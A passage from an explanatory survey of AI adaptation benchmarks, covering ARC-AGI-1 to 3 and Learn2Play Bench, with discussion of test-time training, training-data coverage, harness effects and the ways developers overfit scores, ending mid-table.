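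The puzzles are designed to hold knowledge and practice roughly equal across test-takers. They need no language or facts, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and basic geometry. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues say in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four. Practice on a puzzle's rule is limited to its few examples. But the score counts only solved puzzles, so a system that has practised on a million similar ones gets the same credit as one that has practised on none.

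Some of the puzzles are kept secret to prevent outright memorisation. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and a private set of 100. ARC-AGI-2 has a private set of 120, which competition entries attempt offline, and a "semi-private" set of another 120 for commercial models. The semi-private set is less secure because testers have to send its puzzles to the companies' servers.

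Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In a study of the public evaluation puzzles, cited in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), the average person solved only 60.2%, though 97.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one participant. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two untrained people had solved. These puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the foundation to run the competitions.

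### Program search and test-time training

The system that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force. It tried combinations of operations from a hand-written library until one reproduced the examples. Only the choice of program adapts to the puzzle. If the library has no operation for sliding, the search can find that rule only by combining other operations, and there are soon too many longer programs to try. A library of 100 operations allows 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step ones.

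Program search can still solve some puzzles without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system that looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each.

In 2024, the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, as ARC Prize (2024) reported. The breakthrough was test-time training, in which a system updates a model's weights on the examples of the puzzle it is about to solve. Akyürek and colleagues' version works like this:

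1. It sets one example aside as a practice test and keeps the others as examples. In the sliding puzzle, it might set aside the third. The first two fit both mirroring and sliding, so a model that expected mirroring would get the practice test wrong, and the weight update would push it towards sliding.
2. It makes more practice tests by flipping or rotating the whole puzzle or swapping its colours. A quarter turn clockwise changes "slide right" into "slide down", but the examples still agree with one another.
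3. It trains a small add-on to the model's weights on up to 250 of these practice tests.
4. It answers several transformed versions of the real test input, reverses the transformations, and submits the two answers that win a vote.
5. It starts the next puzzle with a fresh add-on.

This is close to MAML's inner loop, with the examples as the support set. In tests on 80 puzzles, it raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy about sixfold. Without the flips, rotations and colour swaps, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles. It solved 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one add-on, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning the particular puzzle. An eight-billion-parameter model solved 53.0% of the public evaluation puzzles, and 61.9% when combined with a system that writes programs. Both models had first trained on synthetic puzzles.

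### Reasoning models and refinement loops

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their weights stay fixed, but the models can propose a rule in the text, check it against the examples and try another. The text varies enormously in length. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

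A refinement loop does some of this checking outside the model. The model writes a candidate rule, often as a computer program, and the harness runs it on the examples and reports any mismatch. If the model had proposed mirroring, the rule would have failed on the third example and the model would have tried again. The loop adapts the candidate rule by testing it against the examples, so it can't catch a wrong rule that fits all of them. Mirroring would have passed if there had been only the first two examples.

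The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Later in December 2025, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, at under $8 per puzzle.

All scores below are on hidden puzzles. The 2025 scores come from ARC Prize (2025), and the June and November 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's results table. The December 2026 result comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

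| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner (program search) | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | Best competition score (test-time training) | 55.5% | – |
| November 2025 | Competition winner, NVARC (test-time training) | – | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | – | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
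| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner, Yi-Chia Chen | – | 91.25% |

ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table since June 2026 have the same score, 98.5%. ARC-AGI-2 is close to saturation too, since GPT-6.2's lead over Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (94.2%) is about two puzzles out of 120. It is still useful for comparing weaker models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 61.3%.

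The competition result is more surprising because entries have to run offline on limited hardware. Four teams passed the 85% target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a year after the winner scored 24.03%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four graphics cards and a twelve-hour limit. Frieder compressed an open-weight language model to fit the hardware and ran several copies, which wrote and tested programs separately. Another agent inspected and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

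Running offline prevents a system from looking anything up or sending puzzles out, but it does not limit what the language model learned before the competition.

### Beating a hidden test without leaking it

A developer who has never seen the private puzzles can still prepare a model for them. *ARC-AGI-3* outlines a simple procedure that starts from the public ones:

1. Ask a model to invent many more puzzles of the same kind.
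2. Have it solve them and write out its reasoning.
3. Check the answers and discard the wrong ones. If each invented puzzle comes with a short program for its rule, a computer can work out the correct grid.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
5. Repeat with the improved model until the invented puzzles, perhaps millions of them, densely cover the space of likely rules.

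Starting from the sliding puzzle, a model might invent others in which cells slide down, stop at an obstacle, or slide only if they are red. If one of the private puzzles has cells that slide down until they hit a grey block, the model has already practised on a nearly identical puzzle, even though nobody leaked the private one.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that such coverage could greatly reduce or even remove the need to adapt during the test. "Remove" seems too strong under this reference's definition of adaptation, because however many puzzles a model has practised on, it still needs the examples to tell whether to slide the cells or mirror them. Coverage removes the need to come up with an unfamiliar rule, which turns rule learning into task recognition. A no-context baseline would not detect this change, because a model that learns the rule and a model that recognises it both score zero without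 the examples. The regression experiments had the same problem when stored slopes lay very close together.

Some developers openly use synthetic data. NVARC, the 2025 winner, relied heavily on it. VARC, a small network that treats the puzzles as images, trained on about 400,000 extra examples from a generator called RE-ARC and scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) reports a best score of 40.0% for VARC trained without that data. The amount of training also differed, so the extra examples may not explain the whole gap.

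This extra training raises a model's score without making it any more efficient at acquiring skills, which is what Chollet set out to measure. It is within the benchmark's rules, and a model that can recognise millions of puzzle rules from three examples each is useful.

### The colour code

ARC Prize believes that leading reasoning models have benefited from this kind of coverage, whether or not their developers intended it. Its main published evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained only grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or of which colour each digit stood for, but the model's colours match those in ARC's standard display.

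Coincidence is a poor explanation, because even assigning two of ARC's ten colours at random would get both right only once in 90 tries. The model must have learned the code in training and recognised the format from the digits alone.

This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but weak evidence about how it solved the puzzle. The colour code appears wherever people display or discuss the public puzzles, so a model could learn it from ordinary web pages without training on generated puzzles. The line also isn't evidence that Gemini had seen this hidden puzzle before. Chollet and colleagues think that familiarity with ARC helps models solve the puzzles, but acknowledge that they don't know by how much.

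Measuring the effect would require puzzles whose rules differ from anything in the public sets. If a model did much worse on these than on the usual hidden puzzles, and people did not, the likely reason would be that its training data had covered the usual puzzles' rules. *ARC-AGI-3* says benchmark designers will have to make private test sets deliberately unlike the public examples.

### A small network that trained on its test puzzles

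Researchers can find out exactly what the training data contributed to a small network's performance. In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network whose design it likened to the brain. HRM reportedly scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only about 1,000 puzzles, and the claim spread widely. Two months later, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported a series of checks on HRM.

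The model scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize considered this drop larger than usual but not a sign of serious overfitting, which might have lowered the score to 10% or less. The model scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The brain-inspired design made little difference, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points. Letting the model revise its answer repeatedly mattered much more. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score on the public puzzles.

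The training set accounted for most of the rest. It contained the examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles on which HRM would be tested. When ARC Prize trained the network on the examples from those 400 alone, it still scored 31%, only about 10 points lower than with all 960.

ARC Prize did not regard this as a leak, because the answers to the test inputs stayed hidden. The network was trained on the examples that every solver gets, but at test time it received only the test input and an ID number for the puzzle. It had to learn during training which rule each ID stood for, so it could not attempt a puzzle whose ID it had not been trained on.

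In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested how much the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simplified successor to HRM with 7 million parameters, depends on the puzzle ID. TRM solved 40% of the public evaluation puzzles with the correct IDs, but none with a blank ID or another puzzle's ID. They suggest that the ID works as a key for retrieving a stored program, making the network resemble "a neural hash map over puzzles".

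The network worked out each rule from the puzzle's own examples during the phase called training, and later recalled it. ARC Prize wrote of "memorizing solutions" to the evaluation puzzles, which describes the recall but not the earlier learning.

ARC Prize did not have time to train HRM on each test puzzle separately, which would have prevented it from learning from the other test puzzles, but guessed that it would score about 21%. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck later ran this experiment with TRM and VARC, starting from random weights for each puzzle. TRM's best score was 19.6%, close to the guess for HRM, and VARC's was 35.5%. Pretraining on the public training puzzles raised these scores to 37.5% for TRM and 40.0% for VARC. They ran each setting only once, but the difference between the two networks is large. TRM depended heavily on pretraining, while VARC learned most of what it needed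 from the test puzzle itself.

An even smaller network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and also starts from scratch on every puzzle. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, because a rule takes less space to store than a list of cells. This resembles the penalty on stored information that Yin and colleagues used to stop image classifiers from memorising. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card.

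In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on both the public training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles' examples. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after an hour and a half on one graphics card. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in the 2026 competition, well above the previous year's winning score on the private set.

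### Adaptation or loophole?

Training on a test puzzle's examples is legitimate in these benchmarks, because each puzzle is a task and its examples are the context the solver is supposed to use. This differs from most of machine learning, where a system should not train on its test data. The solver can adapt by reading the examples in a prompt or by taking gradient steps on them, and it fails without them either way. MAML also takes gradient steps on its support set, which is accepted practice.

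A better objection is to training on all the test puzzles together. A system that does this can learn from 399 other test puzzles while working on one, which a person given a single puzzle can't do. TRM originally scored 44.6% this way, but never more than 37.5% when Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck made it tackle each puzzle separately. The claim that HRM learned from about 1,000 puzzles was misleading for a similar reason, since readers could easily assume that none of them were test puzzles.

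When designers add flips, rotations and colour swaps, they give the system prior knowledge that a puzzle still makes sense after it is turned round or recoloured. One might also object that this solves part of the problem for the system, but it seems fair because people bring much the same knowledge to the puzzles.

These networks learn from very little data, but the large amount of computation they need is harder to excuse under Chollet's definition. In Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's longer runs, the network trained on versions of each example about 100,000 times, which took between 22 and 30 minutes per puzzle on a powerful graphics card, while people need about 30 seconds. Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that TRM gets 10.75 of its 40 points from voting across 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle.

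They nevertheless give clearer evidence of adaptation than the leading models do. When VARC starts from random weights and solves a puzzle after seeing only that puzzle's examples, it can't be recognising a rule from earlier practice. GPT-6.2 solves far more puzzles and may well be better at working out new rules, but we can't tell from its 95.8% score how many of the rules were new to it.

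## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions, from under 1% to 100% in eight months

By early 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation believed that developers' training data covered many of the rules in its grid puzzles. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The best model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the games in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

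### How a game works

The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a language model receives the grid as text. A game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so an agent can reason for as long as it needs before each move.

Suppose the first screen shows a small blue square, grey walls and a red ring. The player presses a key and the square moves up, so the square is probably the player's piece. The player steers it onto the ring, but nothing happens. The ring may be only decoration, or it may work once the player has collected something. The examples in an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle supply all the evidence at the start, whereas in these games the player has to choose its own experiments, as in Alchemy, and also work out the goal.

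Each game is one task. The latent is its set of rules, including the win condition, and the context is the player's moves and the screens that follow them. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Later levels combine the earlier rules with new ones, so the player has to remember what it has learned and add to it.

As in the grid puzzles, the designers allowed only core knowledge, which here includes collisions and gravity. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game's public name is a four-character code, because its working title might hint at the goal.

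### Keeping the games distinct and luck out

The designers wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test for any two games. They are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the combined length of separate programs for each.

This test is lenient. Suppose each game needs a 400-line program. The pair fails only if a single program of 400 lines or fewer solves both games. If the two solutions share 300 lines, the combined program has 500 lines and the pair passes, although three-quarters of each solution is the same. The test catches near-duplicates, but an agent may still find parts of the next game familiar.

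Other checks test whether an agent could win a game by luck. One program plays random moves for up to a million steps and must not beat any level after the tutorial. Another maps the states a player can reach and estimates how often random play would win, which the designers limited to once in 10,000 tries. The limit is evidently looser for tutorial levels, since a random player wins the first level of one public game once in 355 tries.

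A preview contest in the summer of 2025, which tested agents on three hidden games, had been vulnerable to search. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small network that predicted which actions would change the screen. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had reached and scored 6.71%. Both tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination.

### Human testers and hidden games

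Ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. They got no instructions and had only one attempt, which usually lasted up to 20 minutes. A game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten finished every level. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidates, and the final benchmark has 135 games.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

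Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private, for the offline competition. That makes more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The designers also made the private games harder and gave them mechanics that overlap little with the public ones. Generating thousands of variations on the public games should therefore cover less of the hidden test than it would have with ARC-AGI-2.

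### The score, worked through

The benchmark counts how many actions an agent needs, compared with people who were also playing for the first time. For each level, the designers rank the people who finished it by their number of actions and take the one in the middle, or the third of four or five. With h for that person's count and a for the agent's, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An uncompleted level scores zero. Because the efficiency ratio is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

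Suppose the human baseline is ten actions on every level.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The game score is 4/15, or 26.7%, although the agent completed four of the five levels. The benchmark's overall score is the average of the scores for all games. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. By then, completing the level would earn at most 4% of the credit.

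The paper's text caps the score for beating people on a level at 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which gives a maximum of 132%. If the agent in the example had finished level 1 in five actions, its game score would be 28.8% by the formula and 27.7% by the text. The formula also assumes five levels per game, but the paper requires at least six. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that the public games have 183 levels in total, or about seven each.

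A separate cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes four of five levels can't score above 10/15, however quickly it plays. To score 100%, an agent must complete every level, but it doesn't have to match people on each one, because extra credit from fast levels can make up for slow ones.

### From 0.5% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. The table combines scores on the semi-private games from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal.

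| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns come from different harnesses, and mixing them exaggerates the rise. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports in September compared Astra's 99.9%, from the provider adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, from the standard harness. On the standard harness alone, the best score in the table rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, so the benchmark is not saturated there. The harness also affects the ranking, since Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 in one column and trails it in the other.

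The games still separate weaker models, including some that do well on grid puzzles. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%, respectively. Working out a rule from ready-made examples is evidently not enough to play these games well.

### What the two harnesses keep

The standard harness gives every model the same short prompt, which tells it that it is playing a game and should try to win. The model gets no tools. It can carry forward what it writes in its visible replies, but the harness discards its private reasoning after each move.

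Suppose a model reasons that the red blocks are doors, then replies only with a key press. On its next turn, it can see the key press but not the reasoning, so it may have to work out again that the blocks are doors. To avoid this, the model has to recognise which conclusions it will need later and write them down.

The provider adapter instead uses the model developer's own method for managing long conversations. This method keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the conversation becomes too long, replaces the older part with a summary (compaction).

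OpenAI had tested both settings in July with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. The official harness had been dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the limit allowed at most 42 screens, and in longer games the model would lose the earliest ones. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official results.

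OpenAI reported a single score for the two changes together, so its experiment can't show how much each contributed. Astra's results at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model reasons privately, give some indication.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
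| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With effort set to "none", there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. The handling of older history probably accounts for much of that. On the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, likely because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

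The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard harness by arguing that using one method, without provider-specific settings, makes comparisons fair. The dispute was partly about whether the interface ARC Prize used for OpenAI's models lacked features that Claude's already had. ARC Prize has published both scores since September, but it still thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

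The provider adapter seems the fairer test for the narrower question of whether a model can adapt. It lets the model keep its earlier thoughts between moves, as a person would, and contains no advice about the games. The gap between the harnesses is also some evidence that the models were adapting, because a model that had memorised complete solutions would have little use for its earlier thoughts about the current game. This evidence is limited, since a model that already knew the rules would still need to remember its plan and progress.

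### Astra's notes, tools and action counts

In the standard harness, Astra wrote notes to itself to keep track of the game. In one game with extendable mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for the mechanisms in colours 8 and 10. In another, it recorded the turn number and its position, and noted that it was facing west and carrying nothing. ARC Prize describes these notes as an algebraic shorthand that Astra developed as it played. They were more precise and compact than other models' notes.

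ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra started with a program to find routes, then added one for the combat rules and one for the patrols' movements. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. This checking is good evidence of task inference because it lets a model discover that its idea of the rules is wrong.

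With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. It now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands the mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

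However, only moves in the game count towards the score, which favours Astra over the human testers because it could reason at length before each move without lowering its score. The human testers earned $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to press keys and see what happened. They also had nowhere to take notes. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

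A very low action count is also ambiguous evidence of adaptation. A new player spends some moves finding out how the game works, and a player who already knew the rules could skip them, as the wall reader did in the button room. Nobody has calculated the best possible learner's score for these games, but the designers have estimated the fewest moves that a player who knew all the rules would need. If an agent came close to that number on levels that introduce a new rule, that would suggest it had met the rule before, which a comparison with the human baseline can't reveal.

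### The offline competition

Entries to the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition faced much tighter limits. They had to play hidden games with no network access, using one graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, and finish the whole test within nine hours (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). An agent playing 55 games one after another would have just under ten minutes for each. The median attempt by a human tester took 7.4 minutes.

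Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Frieder reached 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard with the same compressed open-weight model he used in his ARC-AGI-2 entry. His agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, so they aren't lost when its context window fills up. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so everything the agent learned about a particular game was in its context or its files. One submission switched after six hours to weights he had trained beforehand by reinforcement learning.

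These scores are well below GPT-6.2's, but they are in some ways more reliable evidence. Testing commercial models might leak the games, which can't happen with offline agents. Prizewinners also have to publish their programs, so anyone can inspect them.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examined one agent's scripts, notes and logs with three different underlying models. The agent reused scripts within a task but abandoned most of them when it moved on, keeping general rules and dropping level-specific details. Its most damaging mistake was to carry over a fixed number that no longer applied, which it learned to fix by turning the number into a setting it could change. Both the mistake and the fix are hard to explain as recall of a stored solution.

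### Two kinds of overfitting

ARC Prize distinguishes two ways developers can raise a score without making a system more generally capable. The first, task-specific overfitting, means building an agent with knowledge of the public games and testing it on them. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by pure memorisation, replaying recorded human moves.

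Bedi describes a less obvious case, in which an agent using GPT-5.6 scored 100% on the public games and wrote manuals for them. The weaker Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using these manuals. Reading a manual is a useful skill, but Gemini did not have to discover the rules itself.

Scores on the public games are therefore poor evidence, even when nobody replays moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several self-reported results between 99% and 100%. One of the best-documented harnesses, Schema, has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. But they used a higher effort setting to replay every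 game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, so the final score includes repeat attempts, while the human baseline counts only first attempts.

Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer might train it on thousands of generated games similar to those in the benchmark, or give it a harness with strategies suited to them. Hidden games prevent task-specific overfitting but not this kind.

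ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that success with an engineered harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

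These two results support the weaker conclusion that the harness carried over to one new game, TR87, and failed on another, BP35. Neither was among the researchers' three games. The harness let the model search its record of past screens with code, a method that isn't specific to one game. Opus 4.6 could play TR87 when the harness managed its memory, so its overall score of 0.5% understated its ability to adapt.

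ARC Prize also predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning. Astra's behaviour fits that prediction, since it built models of the games' rules without instructions to do so from a harness like Schema.

### How much of the score is adaptation?

Several findings make a good case that the leading models adapt. The semi-private games are hidden and differ from the public ones. Random play almost never gets past a tutorial, so a high score needs more than luck. Astra's notes and programs contain rules specific to the game it was playing, and it revised its programs when later levels added new rules.

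*Continual-ARC* (2026) had Kimi K3.1 Pro play a series of ARC-AGI-3 games. Alone, the model solved 25.8% of the levels. With a harness called prime-agent, it solved 65.8%, and the same share when the experimenters wiped the harness's stored memory. Memory from earlier games therefore gave no measurable benefit, and the agent's success came from how it played each game. An agent that took better notes might still have benefited from them.

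The main doubt is whether models were trained on similar games. Developers could generate practice games in bulk, as with the grid puzzles, because a computer can check whether an agent has won. The novelty test would not prevent this, because it only compares the benchmark's games with one another. ARC Prize tries to discount scores that come from targeting the benchmark, but it can't inspect a company's training data. GPT-6 and its successors may have been trained on such games, but there is no direct evidence of this, such as the colour code that revealed Gemini's familiarity with ARC puzzles.

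As with the grid puzzles, a model would still have to adapt even after heavy practice. But it might only have to recognise familiar mechanics, such as doors, patrols and extendable arms, and work out how they fit together. Astra's results don't show whether it did this or came up with rules it had never met. The same uncertainty applies to AdA's success in XLand.

Action counts alone won't show whether an agent is adapting or relying on memorisation. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes evaluations that change the task to see whether an agent's reasoning changes with the evidence. In these games, an experimenter could reverse a rule halfway through a level. An agent that tracks the evidence should notice the first failed prediction and revise its model, while one that relies on a familiar pattern should keep repeating moves that no longer work.

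The games are also deterministic. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so one clear experiment can be enough to establish a rule. This suits agents that write rules as programs. The games lack the randomness that misled agents in the simplified version of Alchemy, and every level has a definite end.

ARC Prize similarly sees Astra's result as a sign of real progress towards generalisation, but not proof of AGI, because the games are closed and lack the open-endedness of the real world. It calls the result "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". It is developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the new tasks will require new ideas instead of new uses for known ones, to target what the organisers call the invention gap.

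## Learn2Play Bench: text games with unfamiliar rules

When an agent improves at a familiar kind of task, its score doesn't show whether it learned something new during the test or used knowledge from pretraining. On a very familiar benchmark, an agent may succeed with almost no learning.

ALFWorld is a set of text games about household chores, such as finding a bowl, cleaning it and putting it in a cabinet. Trained language agents complete about 90% of them. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) examines what that figure means using a simple script. The script ranks each kind of furniture by how often it held the target object in the training games, then searches the room in that order. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there, and once it finds the object, it runs a fixed routine for the chore. It solved all 134 unseen games, while the hand-coded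 expert that comes with the benchmark solves 90.3%.

Another version of the script ignored the room descriptions and solved every game using only the list of permitted actions that the game gives at each step. That list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is in that cabinet.

The strongest trained agent that Chen and Chen tested, GiGPO-7B, solved 91.8% of the unseen games. It still solved 74.6% when they blanked out every description, but only 23.9% when they also added false "take" actions to the action list. It also made little use of the results of its actions. When an action silently failed, the agent repeated it in only 13 of 403 cases, perhaps because such failures never happened in its training.

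The script adapts a little, since it keeps searching until it finds the bowl. But it only has to infer the bowl's location, so even a perfect score on ALFWorld is poor evidence that an agent can work out an unfamiliar rule.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid familiar rules by inventing new ones for 20 text games. Some of the games have rules that contradict common sense. In SynergyCorp, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion, while working hard does not. The agent gets a goal and a list of available actions, reads the result of each action, and receives a score at the end of the attempt. It then plays again with the same weights. As in ARC-AGI-3, the games are deterministic.

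Ten games are identical on every attempt. In GemForge, the agent combines ingredients to make gems, and the recipes and ingredients stay the same, so it can remember moves that worked. The other ten keep the same rule but change what the agent sees. In Poisoner, the agent serves dishes to a king with hidden tastes. The menu changes between attempts but his tastes do not, so it helps to remember what he likes rather than which menu position worked.

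Agents get ten attempts at each of the five hardest games and five at each of the others. Each of the hardest games counts three times as much as each of the others, so together they make up half of the overall result. Each agent plays every game in three separate runs, with no memory of the other runs.

### Learning gain and learning slope

The benchmark converts each score to a percentage of a reference score. For 14 of the games, this is the best possible score, which the designers worked out exactly. The reference scores for the other six rely on estimates or partial proofs. These six games carry 40% of the total weight because three of them count triple.

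Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 45 and 65 in its five attempts at a game. The four measures are then:

- **Max**, the highest score in a run: 65. The benchmark averages this peak over the three runs.
- **Mean**, the average over all attempts: 42.
- **Learning gain**, the average of the last attempts minus the average of the first. With five attempts it compares the last two with the first two, and with ten attempts the last three with the first three. Here it is (45 + 65)/2 − (20 + 30)/2 = 30.
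- **Learning slope**, the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores: 10.5 points per attempt.

With five attempts, the middle score affects neither the gain nor the slope. Both measures also favour agents that start with low scores, because an agent that begins at 90 can gain at most 10 points.

### Results with and without memory

Most of the comparisons use OpenCode, an open-source harness that lets a model write files and run programs. The table shows some of these results, along with results from Claude Code (Anthropic's harness) and from simpler set-ups that either keep full records of earlier attempts or discard them.

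| Model and set-up | Learning gain | Learning slope | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | +23.0 | +5.22 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
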